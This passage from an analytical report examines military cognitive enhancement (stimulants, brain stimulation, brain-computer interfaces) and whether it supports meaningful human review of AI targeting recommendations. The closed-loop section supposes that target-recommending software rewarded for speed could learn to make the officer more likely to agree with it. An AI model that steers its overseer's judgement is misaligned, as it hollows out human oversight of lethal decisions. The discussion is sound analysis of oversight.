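A US Army trial looked for drawbacks as well as benefits. Duffy, Feltman and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations associated with transcranial direct current stimulation for enhancement*, gave 27 soldiers two sessions of real stimulation, each at 2 milliamps for 30 minutes, and one sham session. The main electrode, placed over the left front of the brain, served as the anode in one real session and the cathode in the other. The soldiers had slept at least six hours, so the trial tested enhancement rather than the restoration of performance lost to fatigue.

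Anodal and cathodal stimulation both made soldiers faster and more accurate at matching digits with symbols, a test of executive function. Soldiers remembered shorter strings of digits with cathodal stimulation. Men reacted slightly faster on one attention test with anodal stimulation, from 484 to 473 milliseconds, but women did not. Duffy and colleagues checked many outcomes and accepted a fairly high rate of false positives, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

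They also report that the anode increased risk-taking, but they measured how steeply soldiers discounted a later payment compared with a smaller immediate one, which is closer to impatience than to recklessness with weapons. The average discount rate among men rose from 0.016 to 0.084, but the standard deviation was 0.243, so a few people probably account for most of the rise. Among women, the average fell slightly. Even so, a commander would want to rule out greater impatience in someone who decides whether to wait for another photograph.

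Nobody can yet predict who will benefit from electrical brain stimulation. Van der Groen and colleagues describe a failed attempt to find the best combination of ten stimulation settings; the underlying studies differed too much. They also cite an experiment in which the same person's brain connections responded very differently across three sessions of real current but were fairly stable across sham sessions. *Facilitating Novice Visual Search with tES over rIFG* (December 2025) reports that novices' gains in identifying targets depended on their initial performance. Even if that result holds, stimulation may not help an experienced analyst.

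Physical side effects are mostly itching and tingling, but only three of the 11 military trials reported on them. One participant had a skin lesion that healed within a week. *Transcranial Direct Current Stimulation Use in Warfighting* argued in 2019 that the risks are manageable and that stimulation could improve planning and other parts of command decisions. The later trials give little support to the claim about command decisions, because they mostly tested attention, search, memory and self-control, and none had people check a decision aid.

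### Three kinds of brain-computer interface

An active interface responds to a deliberate mental command. An officer might imagine moving her right hand to approve a target and her left hand to reject it. A reactive interface uses the brain's response to an external stimulus. Software could flash small sections of a satellite image at her several times a second and mark those that triggered the brief brain signal that occurs when a person notices something important. A passive interface, such as a drowsiness monitor, reads her state without any command from her.

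All three need a decoder. The device amplifies the signal, filters out noise and measures features such as the strength of a rhythm at a particular spot. Software then compares these features with examples recorded while the officer's intention was known, and picks the most probable match. The designer can make the software wait for stronger evidence before acting, which reduces unintended commands but makes the interface slower and more likely to miss intended ones.

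A reactive interface might speed up a search, but it is less useful for verification. If an officer is looking for military vehicles, her brain may respond strongly to a truck and hardly at all to a playground. The software would then show her more pictures of trucks, and she would be less likely to see a detail, such as the playground, that should stop a strike.

### How fast an interface is

Engineers compare interfaces by how much information each selection carries:

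bits per selection = log₂N + P log₂P + (1 − P) log₂[(1 − P) ÷ (N − 1)]

N is the number of choices and P is the chance that the machine registers the right one. The formula assumes all choices are equally likely and mistakes are spread evenly among the wrong choices. The comparison below uses illustrative figures for a scalp interface that spells out text and for an ordinary typist at 40 words a minute.

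| | Scalp interface | Keyboard |
|---|---|---|
| Choices | 36 | 36 |
| Accuracy | 90% | 98% |
| Selections per minute | 12 | 200 |
| Bits per selection | 4.19 | 4.93 |
| Bits per minute | 50 | 985 |

The keyboard is about 20 times faster, almost entirely because each selection takes less time. Implanted electrodes pick up a clearer signal and can narrow the gap considerably, but they require brain surgery.

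The officer only has to accept or reject each target, so errors matter more than typing speed. An interface that is right 90% of the time would register the wrong answer for one target in ten. Reading her intention five times and taking the majority would cut the error rate to about 0.9% if the mistakes were independent. At five seconds per reading, however, this would take 25 of her 120 seconds to replace a mouse click. She spends nearly all her time looking and thinking, and an interface that only transmits her answer does not shorten either.

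The case for brain-computer interfaces is stronger for people whose hands are busy or who control several machines. Mantellassi and Madziwa consider drone control one of the most likely military uses and expect interfaces to direct swarms. People with surgical implants have already piloted a simulated aircraft. But with a good autopilot, a pilot may need only a few commands, such as left, right, climb and descend. At 90% accuracy, each choice among four commands carries about 1.4 bits of information, and the autopilot handles the rest of the flying. A person who directs a swarm this way gives general orders and may know very little about what any one drone is doing.

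### DARPA's N3 programme

The most ambitious attempt to build a brain interface for healthy troops was DARPA's N3 programme. *Next-Generation Nonsurgical Neurotechnology* describes the goal as a portable device that would work without surgery and could read from and write to 16 separate channels in 16 cubic millimetres of brain tissue (a cube about 2.5 millimetres across) within 50 milliseconds. It would help service members control drones, defend computer networks or work with a computer on several tasks at once.

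IEEE Spectrum's *DARPA Funds Ambitious Brain-Machine Interface Program* reported that six teams would try to match the performance of implanted electrodes within four years. DARPA (2019) planned human trials for the last phase. Codon's *DARPA Neurotechnology*, a history of the agency's brain research, puts the budget at $125 million or more.

A team at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory planned a series of demonstrations in which a person would first control a prosthetic limb, then control a swarm of drones, and finally take part in a realistic cyber-defence exercise. By November 2024 the team had reached an earlier, more basic milestone. The laboratory's *A New Path to Noninvasive Brain-Computer Interface* reported that brain tissue moves by tens of nanometres when its cells are active, and that a laser system could detect this movement. The team still had to show that it could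 record the signal through a person's scalp and skull.

Another team, led by the research organisation Battelle, worked on tiny particles that turn magnetic energy into electrical energy near brain cells. Battelle entered the second phase in December 2020 and planned to improve the particles and test equipment for writing information to the brain.

DARPA now lists N3 as complete. The programme produced useful science, but nothing an officer could wear on shift. DARPA's description of a newer programme, Firefox, suggests that N3 did not produce the headset DARPA wanted. In it, DARPA says that non-invasive methods still lack precision and that experimental models of the optical approach have a single sensor channel. Firefox would spend a proposed 36 months on scanners that read several brain regions at once.

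### Implants in 2025 and 2026

Implants, developed as medical devices, have advanced much faster. In March 2026 China's regulator approved NEO, an implant made by Neuracle. The first commercial operation took place at a Shanghai hospital on 13 July. *China's BCI Tech Steps Out of the Lab* (2026) describes it as the first in the world for an approved invasive interface. The patient had lost hand function in a car accident ten years earlier. NEO's electrodes sit outside the brain's protective membrane, and software uses their signals to control a glove that helps the patient grasp objects.

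About 120 people in China have had a brain-computer interface implant for more than a month, according to the scientist Hong Bo, cited in 科技区角's *中国脑机接口植入患者人数已达120人* (2026), a report on a Chinese trade site. The report adds that doctors had written 12 commercial prescriptions for NEO by mid-November. Most of the 120 therefore received their implants in trials.

Brain implants are still experimental in the United States. Silverman reports in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that Neuralink received permission in November 2026 for the country's first pivotal trial of such an implant, the kind of trial that can support an application to sell the device. More than 30 people have taken part in the company's studies so far.

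Implanted brain-computer interfaces restore abilities lost to injury or disease. A patient who cannot move may gladly accept surgery to gain slow control of a cursor, but a healthy officer who can already use a mouse has little reason to do so. The number of implants is therefore a poor guide to how soon armed forces will have brain-linked operators.

### What armed forces actually use

Neurotechnology that monitors, stimulates or links operators does not appear to be in routine military use. Mantellassi and Madziwa describe the field as in its very early stages, with much of the research still in laboratories in a few countries. In 2023, Codon found that DARPA had spent more than a billion dollars on neurotechnology and that almost none of the technology was widely used by troops or veterans.

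In the United States, researchers are testing electrical stimulation on service members and studying brain monitoring, while Firefox is a proposal. China has one implant on the market for patients. Davis and colleagues relay reports of research for its armed forces on interfaces and on EEG monitoring of soldiers, but these reports don't show that units use either. Europe's work also looks like preparation. The British defence ministry published a strategic study of human augmentation in 2021, and its scientists helped write the 2025 review of stimulation trials.

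### Closed loops

A closed-loop system combines monitoring with stimulation. A sensor reads the operator's brain activity, AI estimates her state, and a controller adjusts the stimulation current, the display or her workload. The cycle then repeats without anyone giving an order. For military operators this is still a proposal, although DARPA's N3 program aimed to build a single device that could both record and stimulate brain activity, which would have supplied the hardware.

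In *The Modulatory Effect of tDCS Onset Timing in Alleviating Vigilance Decrement*, Pan, Chen and colleagues (2025) examined whether the strength of a slow EEG rhythm could indicate when a person's vigilance was slipping, and so when to start stimulation. Choosing a starting time is one component of a full loop that monitors and stimulates the brain, and is much simpler than adjusting someone's brain activity all night. Such a loop would also have to separate the brain's signals from the electrical noise of its own stimulation.

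A closed loop can also hide the errors of its sensor. Suppose the controller tries to hold the officer's alertness at 80 on a scale of 100:

estimated alertness = true alertness + sensor error

The controller acts only on the estimate. If the sensor reads ten points too high, the controller will stop stimulating when the estimate reaches 80, although the operator's true alertness is 70. The screen will show that she is on target. An ordinary monitor with the same fault would at least show a number that moved as she grew tired, and someone might notice that it did not match her behaviour. This example assumes that stimulation changes alertness reliably, which the military trials do not support.

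The officer may not notice the adjustments either. Weak current often causes no more than a tingle, and only 12 of the 27 soldiers in Duffy and colleagues' study correctly identified which of their three sessions was the sham. Random guessing would give nine on average. Gradual changes are also harder to notice than sudden ones. Like a stimulant, the loop might remove the feeling of tiredness that prompts some people to check more carefully. If it shortened her queue or simplified her display, she could not tell what it had left out.

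Mantellassi and Madziwa raise the more extreme possibility that a machine's input through an interface could be subconscious, so that operators could not tell it from their own thoughts. No device in the military trials comes close to placing a thought about a target in someone's mind. A device could more plausibly change an officer's mood or level of impatience, and the officer could take that feeling as their own and decide differently because of it. Mantellassi and Madziwa also warn that attackers might feed false signals into a connected device.

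The controller's goal matters as much as its accuracy. A controller rewarded for quick decisions may settle on whatever current and display make the officer approve targets fastest. If the same software also recommends the targets, it could in effect learn to make her more likely to agree with it, without anyone intending this. Engineers could reduce the risk by keeping the two systems separate, recording every adjustment and showing it to her. They could also compare how many planted errors she catches in training with the loop on and off.

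## Whether enhancement supports or weakens human judgement

If a device nudged the officer towards agreeing with the software, a person would still be reviewing the strike. Philosophers, lawyers and computer scientists have tried to work out what that person must be able to do for her review to be meaningful. Most of them wrote about autonomous weapons or civilian AI, but their conditions also apply to a reviewer who is tired, drugged or connected to a machine.

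### What judgement requires

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, agree with Roff and Moyes that a person who only presses a button on cue is not in control. They adapt a theory by philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, in which people control an action if the process behind it responds to reasons and is their own. From this they derive two conditions for any system made up of people and machines. The tracking condition is that the system responds to the morally relevant reasons and facts of the situation. The tracing condition is that at least one person who designs or uses the system understands what it can do and that others may hold them responsible for its effects.

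Tracking depends on what would have happened if the facts had been different. If the officer approves a strike on a real command post, we cannot tell whether she judged the target unless we know whether she would have refused had it been a school. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that told wolves from huskies by looking for snow in the background. An officer who approves every target with a confidence score above 90% has the same weakness, because she would also approve a school that scored above 90%.

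A commander could test whether operators notice a decisive fact by giving them pairs of old cases that differ only in the fact that makes the target lawful or unlawful. Suppose one operator approves 90% of the lawful versions and 20% of the unlawful ones, while another approves 90% and 85%. If 5% of real targets are unlawful, the first operator will approve 86.5% of her queue and the second almost 90%. Their overall approval rates would be similar, although only the first operator's decisions depend much on whether the target is lawful.

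Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, say an effective overseer needs the power to change the outcome, enough knowledge of the situation, self-control and suitable intentions. They define self-control as the ability to decide on any available course of action and carry it out. They list severe sleep deprivation and the influence of substances among the things that can remove it. The officer at 3 a.m. is affected by both lack of sleep and substances to some degree.

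*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) summarises self-control as not being, for example, "fatigued or drunk". Read strictly, that would exclude many people on night shifts because they are tired. The longer definition is more useful because it depends on what the person can do. By that definition, a stimulant supports self-control if it lets the officer concentrate and change her mind, and undermines it if it makes her stick to her first impression.

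We can derive six conditions for the officer from this literature. She needs to understand the situation and the software's limits, as Sterz et al. and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven all require. She also needs time, because Enemark argues in *Loyal Wingmen, Artificial Intelligence, and Cognitive Enhancement* that control is meaningful only if a person can override the AI before it does harm, and this may require time to check whether it has labelled a target correctly.

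An officer also needs to be able to check whether a system lets her do what she ought to do. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that operators have a duty to find this out, and that designers must not make it unduly difficult. Self-control requires accurate self-monitoring, since an officer who cannot tell that her attention is failing will not ask for relief. Neither they nor Sterz and colleagues treat self-monitoring as a separate condition, but Sterz and colleagues suggest training overseers to notice failing attention sooner.

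The fifth condition is real freedom to refuse. Sterz and colleagues rule out "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does nothing. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) similarly defines control as requiring awareness, room to decide and a capacity to intervene, though it favours the term "command". Paperwork can also reduce this freedom. If the officer must write a report each time she rejects a target but not when she approves one, she may approve targets she doubts.

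The last condition, traceable responsibility, comes from Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven and is connected to freedom to refuse. In *Don't blame me* (2026), people oversaw a drone that crashed, and those without a meaningful choice felt that they knew less and had done less to cause the crash. This finding is about how people felt, but an officer who thinks her decision makes no difference has less reason to open last week's imagery.

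### The case that enhancement supports judgement

The simplest argument for enhancement is that the officer will be on duty with or without a stimulant. If nobody can relieve her at 3 a.m., the choice is between an exhausted reviewer and a more alert one. She cannot understand, check or refuse an AI recommendation while she is nodding off, and a stimulant makes her less likely to nod off. This argument seems right in an emergency, or in a small cell with no spare staff.

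Another argument is that enhancement could help people keep pace with machines. Enemark cites a RAND study by Anika Binnendijk and colleagues, who predict that brain-computer interfaces could become the only way for people to do this and stay effectively engaged in decisions. Nørgaard and Linden-Vørnle argue that such interfaces could close the "responsibility gap", where a machine causes harm and nobody can fairly be held responsible. A person who can intervene faster may stop a mistake that she would otherwise be too slow to prevent.

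### The case that enhancement weakens judgement

Stimulants may influence the roster, which is set before anyone has to choose between an exhausted reviewer and an alert one. A commander who knows that a pill will keep the reviewer awake has less reason to ask for another shift of staff.

Suppose an operator catches 60% of the software's mistakes when tired and 75% with a stimulant. The share she misses falls from 40% to 25%. If the commander then gives her twice as many targets, she misses a quarter more mistakes than she did before taking the stimulant. In this example, the benefit disappears once her workload grows by 60%.

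Nobody seems to have measured whether commanders respond this way. It is plausible, since the B-2 crews of 2003 relied less on stimulants when they had more chance to nap. But armed forces also run long shifts without drugs, so withholding stimulants would not guarantee shorter hours.

Enhancement could also make a nominal reviewer look adequate. Stimulants most clearly improve reaction speed, which is all that pressing a button on cue requires. An officer might pass a reaction test at 3 a.m. and satisfy an auditor, although nobody has tested whether she would notice a playground near a target. Sterz and colleagues report critics' worry that human oversight may serve mainly to legitimise imperfect AI systems, and certifying reviewers as alert would strengthen that effect.

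Whether enhancement supports or weakens an officer's judgement depends largely on how her commander uses the extra alertness. If her hours and workload stay the same, a drug that improves her checking supports her judgement. If the drug is the reason she is working a double shift, the fair comparison is with the rested colleague who would otherwise have taken over from her.

### Enemark on cyborg drone warfare

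Enemark examines the argument from speed using the example of the "loyal wingman", an armed drone that uses AI and flies beside a crewed fighter jet. Several air forces are developing these drones, and the US Air Force has envisaged up to five for each jet. The pilot would give general orders and step in when necessary. Enemark fears that in a fast battle a pilot might not notice that the AI had wrongly listed a civilian aircraft as a threat.

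Enemark considers three responses. Armed forces could leave control to the machine, which may be unacceptable. They could slow the machine down, but they would resist doing so while an enemy was speeding up. Or they could enhance the pilot. Drugs take time to work and mainly sustain alertness, so Enemark turns to interfaces that carry data between the pilot's brain and the drones. The brain reacts before the hand moves, so a pilot with such a link might abort a strike sooner and spare civilians.

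Enemark weighs two harms against this benefit. The first applies only to surgical implants. A captured pilot with an implant might still be able to command a nearby armed drone, so the enemy might treat the pilot as a continuing threat. Captors could kill the pilot or remove the implant by force. They might also come to suspect every captured pilot of having an implant, which would weaken the protection that prisoners of war depend on.

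The best reply is that Article 41 of Additional Protocol I protects a person in enemy hands who abstains from hostile acts and does not try to escape, whatever that person might be able to do. Engineers could also design an implant that works only through a transmitter in the cockpit. Neither answer removes the danger entirely, because frightened captors may not wait to find out how an implant works. The risk is a good reason to prefer a device that the pilot can visibly take off, but it does not count against every interface.

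The second harm is to moral agency. Enemark imagines a two-way link in which the drone's AI also sends data straight into the pilot's brain. The pilot might come to feel at one with the AI, and the idea of overriding it would stop making sense. Following Robert Sparrow and Adam Henschke, Enemark compares such a soldier to a minotaur, with a human body and a non-human head.

This harm comes mostly from data sent to the brain, but a quicker order to stop needs only a signal sent from it. A one-way link that could halt a drone but write nothing to the brain would avoid most of the harm. Afina (2019), in *Human Control Is Essential to the Responsible Use of Military Neurotechnology*, insists that users must always be able to override a brain-machine interface, and suggests that a built-in fail-safe might even increase human control over urgent decisions.

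However, the one-way link would not save the pilot much time. It would save the fraction of a second a hand movement takes, but it would not help the pilot notice the mistake any sooner. Enemark points out that flying near the drones already avoids the delay of a few seconds in a satellite connection, and concludes that forces should keep these drones controllable without brain augmentation. That conclusion holds up, though more because the benefit looks small than because of the harms, which nobody has yet observed.

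### Koecke on brain signals that fire weapons

In *Merging man and machine*, an article in the International Review of the Red Cross, Koecke (2025) asks whether a soldier could lawfully fire a weapon through a brain-computer interface. She compares two ways of controlling a machine gun on an uncrewed ground vehicle. With the active interface, the soldier looks for targets through a camera and fires by imagining that he presses a button. With the reactive interface, he watches a rapid series of images, and the gun fires when the computer detects his brain's response to a target. That response comes 250 to 500 milliseconds after the image appears, before he is aware of it. He can switch the system off, but he cannot stop an individual shot.

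Koecke first argues that the weapon cannot work without the soldier's brain. She therefore treats him as part of a weapon system, and the whole system must undergo the weapons review required by Article 36 of Additional Protocol I. The soldier keeps his freedom of action, so he is not himself a weapon, and he retains the status and duties of a combatant.

Koecke also considers whether the soldier can obey the rules of distinction (attacking only military targets) and proportionality, using an example from the roboticist Noel Sharkey. A man without a uniform fires a rifle near an army platoon. He looks hostile but has just shot a wolf that took one of his goats. A soldier with the active interface can hesitate and look again, but the reactive interface may fire as soon as the soldier's brain responds to the rifle.

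The treaty does not mention meaningful human control. Koecke uses the phrase as shorthand for a person's capacity to make a weapon comply with the law predictably, and applies three requirements from a study by Jonathan Kwik. The soldier must understand the weapon and the situation, be able to choose when to use the weapon, and keep the ability to adjust or abort an attack. A trained soldier with a reactive interface could meet the first two requirements but fails the third because he has no veto. Koecke concludes that the reactive interface is unlawful in itself and that the active one is lawful.

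The strongest reply to Koecke relies on testing. Suppose that a soldier's unconscious responses match his later, considered judgement in 999 of 1,000 simulated cases. His intention to hit only lawful targets would then very reliably lead to that result, which is the predictability Koecke asks for. She answers that the duty to spare civilians continues after the tests are over, and that letting the same soldier decide consciously is an obvious precaution. In her view, the reactive interface can at best do as well as the active one.

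That last claim is open to doubt, because civilians can also die when a decision is slow, for example when a gunman is about to fire into a crowd. Koecke also accepts that an autonomous weapon might take better precautions than a human. Her reasoning could therefore lead to the odd result that a machine with no soldier passes the review while a similar one fails because a soldier's brain does part of the recognition.

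She deals better with the argument that modern combat is too fast for conscious decisions. Both sides would have to do without reactive interfaces, so neither would lose a relative advantage as long as both obeyed the law. The pace of combat also depends partly on the weapons that armed forces choose. A force that speeds up the fighting with reactive interfaces cannot then use that speed to justify them. The same reasoning applies to a commander who fills the officer's queue and then says that the officer can keep up only by taking a stimulant.

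For now, performance matters more than the theory. Koecke cites a 2017 US Army study in which participants had to engage armed people and spare unarmed ones. Median error rates were between 5% and 12%, depending on the set-up. At two images a second, a 5% error rate would mean a mistake about every ten seconds, although some of these would be failures to engage an armed person. An interface with that record would fail both Koecke's standard and one based only on testing.

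Koecke acknowledges that her argument has limits. One could argue that precautions belong to the law on individual attacks, in which case armies could lawfully develop reactive interfaces but would have to take constant care when using them. She may also be too lenient towards the active interface, because a decoder can misread an imagined movement and the gun might then fire even though the soldier had consciously decided to wait.

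Her objection applies to an interface that fires. If the same early brain signal could only halt an attack, a false reading would usually result in a missed target instead of a death, and the soldier could consciously resume the attack. Missile defence is an exception, because wrongly halting an interception can also kill people. Sterz and colleagues count reflexively hitting a stop button as a self-controlled act. A stop signal is probably the most defensible military use of a fast interface, and it would provide the benefit Enemark has in mind.

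### The bombing at Tarnak Farms

The best-known dispute about a stimulant and the use of force, which did not involve AI, arose from a bombing in Afghanistan on 18 April 2002. Shortly before 2 a.m. local time, two US F-16 pilots, Majors Harry Schmidt and William Umbach, were returning from a long patrol when they saw gunfire near Kandahar. It came from Canadian infantry training with live ammunition on a range at Tarnak Farms. Schmidt mistook it for an attack and dropped a 500-pound laser-guided bomb, which killed four soldiers and injured eight.

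The Canadian Tarnak Farm Board of Inquiry's *Chronology of Events* (2002) gives the sequence to the second.

| Time (GMT, 17 April) | Event | Seconds from bomb release |
|---|---|---|
| 21:23:34 | Schmidt asks to attack with his cannon | 125 before |
| 21:23:42 | A controller tells the pilots to stand by | 117 before |
| 21:23:45 | Umbach reminds Schmidt to make sure the target is not friendly | 114 before |
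| 21:25:00 | A controller tells them to hold fire | 39 before |
| 21:25:04 | Schmidt reports artillery firing at them and invokes self-defence | 35 before |
| 21:25:39 | Schmidt releases the bomb | 0 |
| 21:26:01 | The bomb hits | 22 after |
| 21:26:11 | A controller orders the pilots to disengage because the troops are friendly | 32 after |

Schmidt had about as much time to decide as the officer in the headquarters has. Another half a minute might well have prevented the deaths. A few minutes later he told Umbach, "I hope that was the right thing to do."

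The board's *Final Report* (2002) calls the pilots' actions the primary cause and finds that the weapons on the ground posed no threat at the aircraft's altitude. But according to the board's *Detailed Findings* (2002), the squadron's planning process had filtered out material that might have prevented the bombing, and neither the pilots nor the crew of the radar aircraft directing them knew about the range. The board thought expectation played a significant role, since Schmidt saw an anti-aircraft weapon where there was only infantry. The pilots' incomplete report of the gunfire then made it harder for the controllers to identify the troops.

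PBS (2002) reported that a joint American and Canadian investigation also blamed Schmidt for failing to exercise proper flight discipline, and that his lawyer said Schmidt believed he had followed procedures given the information he had.

The defence later blamed dextroamphetamine. Enemark cites a Guardian report from January 2003, the month of the pilots' preliminary hearing, headlined "US Pilots Blame Drug for Friendly Fire Deaths".

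CBC News' *Friendly fire case* (2005) reports that in June 2003 the Air Force dropped its charges of involuntary manslaughter and assault against Schmidt and proceeded with a charge of dereliction of duty. He made a deal to avoid a full court martial, and in July 2004 a senior officer found him guilty in a non-judicial hearing. He received a reprimand, lost more than $5,000 in pay and could no longer fly for the Illinois Air National Guard. Umbach accepted a reprimand and retired.

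No court martial therefore tested the claim about the drug, and a later investigation discounted it. A pilot's use of dextroamphetamine would in any case be weak evidence that it caused a mistake. If the drug was nearly as common among F-16 pilots on long night patrols as among B-2 pilots on their shorter combat flights a year later, almost every F-16 pilot who had an accident on such a patrol would have taken it, whether or not it contributed.

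The case does not rule out the drug as a factor either. The board's chronology does not record the dose, when each pilot took it or how long he had been awake. Even with those facts, nobody could say what Schmidt would have done without the tablet. He might have waited, or he might have been sleepier and misread the gunfire in the same way. The planning failure is easier to assess, because a better briefing could have given him information about the range that no stimulant could supply.

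### Consent and responsibility

Schmidt's punishment does not show what caused his decision, because a person can be responsible for an act that a drug influenced. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven contrast two drivers who crash while impaired. The first chose to drink, so responsibility traces back to that choice. Someone secretly drugged the second driver's tea, so responsibility traces back to that person.

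A soldier who takes a stimulant under orders is somewhere between the two drivers. She knows she is taking a drug, but she may not have been free to refuse it or known how it could affect her judgement. Enemark cites Latheef and Henschke, who question whether military research subjects are free to give or withdraw informed consent. Soldiers face the same pressure on operations, where refusing a tablet may keep a pilot off a mission or leave a team one person short.

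Sterz and colleagues distinguish unattractive options from those that are not real. By that standard, an officer who would lose one night's duty by refusing still has a choice. Her consent is much harder to call free if she would be punished for refusing, or if nobody could take her place during an attack.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also discuss a thought experiment by the philosopher Bernard Williams, in which a captain tells a visitor named Jim to choose one prisoner to die, or all of them will. They cite the philosopher Frances Kamm's view that responsibility traces back to the captain, who created the choice. A commander who understaffs a cell and then offers its last officer a tablet does something similar, though far less extreme. The officer may share responsibility for what she approves, but some of it belongs to the commander.

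Knowledge and responsibility can also be split between people. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but do not feel responsible for its use, and commanders who accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Neither group has both the knowledge and the sense of responsibility that the tracing condition requires. Similarly, a military doctor might know that modafinil can make tired people overconfident but not know that the officer will review strikes. The officer's commander knows what she will be doing but may believe that the tablet has fully restored her. To meet the condition, the doctor or the commander would have to learn what the other knows and accept responsibility for letting her decide.

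Closed-loop devices, which adjust the brain automatically, make consent harder still. Kamienski, in *When the Military Brain Merges with an AI-Neural Interface*, observes that a soldier may agree to wear one without being able to understand its influence from moment to moment. He compares the device to autocorrect, which can change a word's meaning before the writer notices. Some patients with deep-brain stimulation have said they felt "like a machine". These patients are ill and have implants, so their reports are only weak evidence of how a healthy officer wearing a headset might feel.

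A drug's effects can also be hard to notice. Kamienski says that people usually feel the effects of stimulants, but F-117 pilots on modafinil mostly could not say with confidence when they had taken it. Unlike a drug, a device can record every adjustment, and an investigator could compare this record with the officer's decisions. The record would help to trace responsibility after a strike, but it would not help the officer to recognise the influence while she was deciding.

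### How each method measures up

In the table, "evidence" means that experiments have measured something close to the condition, whether or not the result was favourable. "Argument" means a reasoned case without a direct test, and "unknown" means too little of either to judge. "Freedom to refuse" covers refusing both the machine's recommendation and the enhancement itself.

| Condition | Stimulants | Sleep management | Monitoring | Brain stimulation | Interfaces |
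|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | Evidence: caffeine helps tired troops on reasoning tests | Evidence: decision-making recovered after eight hours in bed | Argument: no help, because it measures the operator and not the target | Unknown | Argument: AI input may blur into the operator's own view |
| Time | Argument: commanders may use the gain to raise the pace | Argument: helps if the roster adds staff | Argument: false alarms use up staff time | Unknown | Argument: may save a fraction of a second |
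| Ability to check | Unknown: no trial with a decision aid | Evidence, mixed: tired students in Berlin caught more errors than rested ones | Argument: an alarm could bring in a second reviewer | Unknown: no military trial with a decision aid | Argument: a reactive search may hide details that should stop a strike |
| Self-monitoring | Evidence, conflicting: overconfidence on modafinil in some trials | Evidence: even rested people judge themselves poorly | Argument: gives an outside reading of alertness, but not of judgement | Argument: a closed loop may hide changes from the operator | Unknown |
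| Freedom to refuse | Argument: orders can make consent nominal | Argument: a relief officer makes it easier to decline extra duty | Argument: an automatic handover takes the decision away | Argument: nobody can refuse a change they do not notice | Argument: an active interface keeps the veto and a reactive one removes it |
| Traceable responsibility | Argument: depends on who chose the drug and what they knew | Argument: a roster records who set the hours | Argument: whoever sets the alarm threshold shares it | Argument: a log of adjustments would help | Argument: operator, commander and maker may each blame the others |

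## What military doctrine requires of operators

Military doctors who prescribe stimulants follow rules that medical staff write, mostly for aircrew. Commanders who assign officers to work with AI software follow rules on autonomy and AI that policy offices write, mostly for weapons. An officer who takes a stimulant and uses decision-support software in a targeting cell can fall outside both sets of rules.

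### Who may take a stimulant

Singapore's air force has unusually detailed rules on modafinil. Since 2011 it has allowed aircrew to take the drug when they must work through the low point of the body clock and a fatigue model predicts an especially tiring flight. Long missions, several early starts in a row and flights across many time zones can qualify. Use is voluntary, and aircrew receive written information on side effects before they consent.

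Each person first takes 100 mg of the drug on the ground, at least eight hours before bedtime, and fills in a questionnaire the next day. A flight surgeon, a doctor who looks after aircrew, then decides whether that person may use it on operations. Between September 2011 and September 2018, 243 people took the test and 237 (97.5%) passed. Four of the six who failed had headaches, one had diarrhoea and one could not sleep.

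On operations, aircrew may take 200 mg of the drug and then 100 mg every eight hours, up to 400 mg in any 24 hours. They may not stay awake for more than 48 hours while using it.

This procedure can detect a bad physical reaction, but it is a poor test of judgement. The questionnaire lists nine symptoms, such as headache and a fast heartbeat, and leaves a space for others, but has no question about confidence or decisions. Someone the drug had made overconfident would probably report feeling fine. The test dose is also half the first operational dose, and people presumably take it when they are rested, whereas the experiments that found overconfidence on modafinil were done on tired people.

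The 48-hour limit is also generous. The officer got up at 7 a.m., so at 3 a.m. Singapore's rule would let her stay awake for another 28 hours. The limit guards against extreme sleep loss, but being within it is little evidence that she can still weigh an old photograph against a new intercept.

The Dutch air force also used a ground trial. The Belgian researchers recommend training people to monitor themselves on modafinil. This would go further than Singapore's questionnaire, but it is not a Belgian rule.

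American practice also grew out of aviation. In *Air Force scientists battle aviator fatigue*, an Air Force news article from the early 2000s, Woodring reports that dextroamphetamine had been the service's preferred "go pill" for more than 60 years. The Air Force had just approved modafinil for some bomber missions. Woodring describes its use as voluntary and quotes Caldwell's advice to consult a flight surgeon before giving it up early. The approved drugs and missions may well have changed since.

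Air forces also limit how tired aircrew may be when they start work. The US Air Force has long required a rest period before flying duty, normally 12 hours, with time for eight hours of sleep. Commanders can waive such limits.

### Why the rules stop at aircrew

None of these rules applies to staff officers or targeting cells, for good historical reasons. A pilot who falls asleep can lose the aircraft within seconds, and air forces already employ doctors with the power to ground people. Headquarters also have doctors, but usually nobody there is responsible for declaring an analyst unfit to review targets.

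If a military doctor prescribes modafinil to the officer, ordinary medical standards still apply. But the officer may not get a trial dose, and the doctor may not know that she will be approving strikes. If she drinks four cups of coffee instead, no doctor is involved.

A pilot may need a night's rest, a ground test and a flight surgeon's approval before dropping a bomb, while the officer who chose the target needs none of these. This difference makes sense for preventing crashes, but much less for preventing strikes on the wrong building, because the pilot often has little chance to discover the error.

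### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The main American rules on autonomy are in the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023). It does not ban any type of autonomous weapon, as War on the Rocks points out. The directive's central standard, "appropriate levels of human judgment", applies to the design of weapons.

The weapons' controls must be easy for a trained operator to understand, show what the system is doing and include clear steps for switching functions on and off. The armed services must certify that they have trained operators to exercise appropriate judgement. Anyone who authorises the use of, directs or operates one must do so "with appropriate care" and obey the law of war.

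A certificate shows what an operator learned, perhaps months ago, but not whether she is fit to work a given shift. The duty of care comes closer to covering fitness, since a commander who knowingly leaves an exhausted crew in charge of a weapon is arguably not taking appropriate care. But the directive sets no limit on hours, so a commander could equally argue that 20 hours awake was appropriate in the circumstances.

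The directive is much more precise about changes to the machine than about changes to the operator. Three senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. They must approve a weapon once more if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change substantially. The directive requires no review when an operator has gone a night without sleep, though this may change how well the operator and the weapon work together.

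Three senior officials could ask whether the tests before fielding included tired crews, though they cannot review every night shift. The directive already requires realistic operational testing, and one more sentence could require that the tests include a crew at the end of a night shift.

### Whether it covers decision aids

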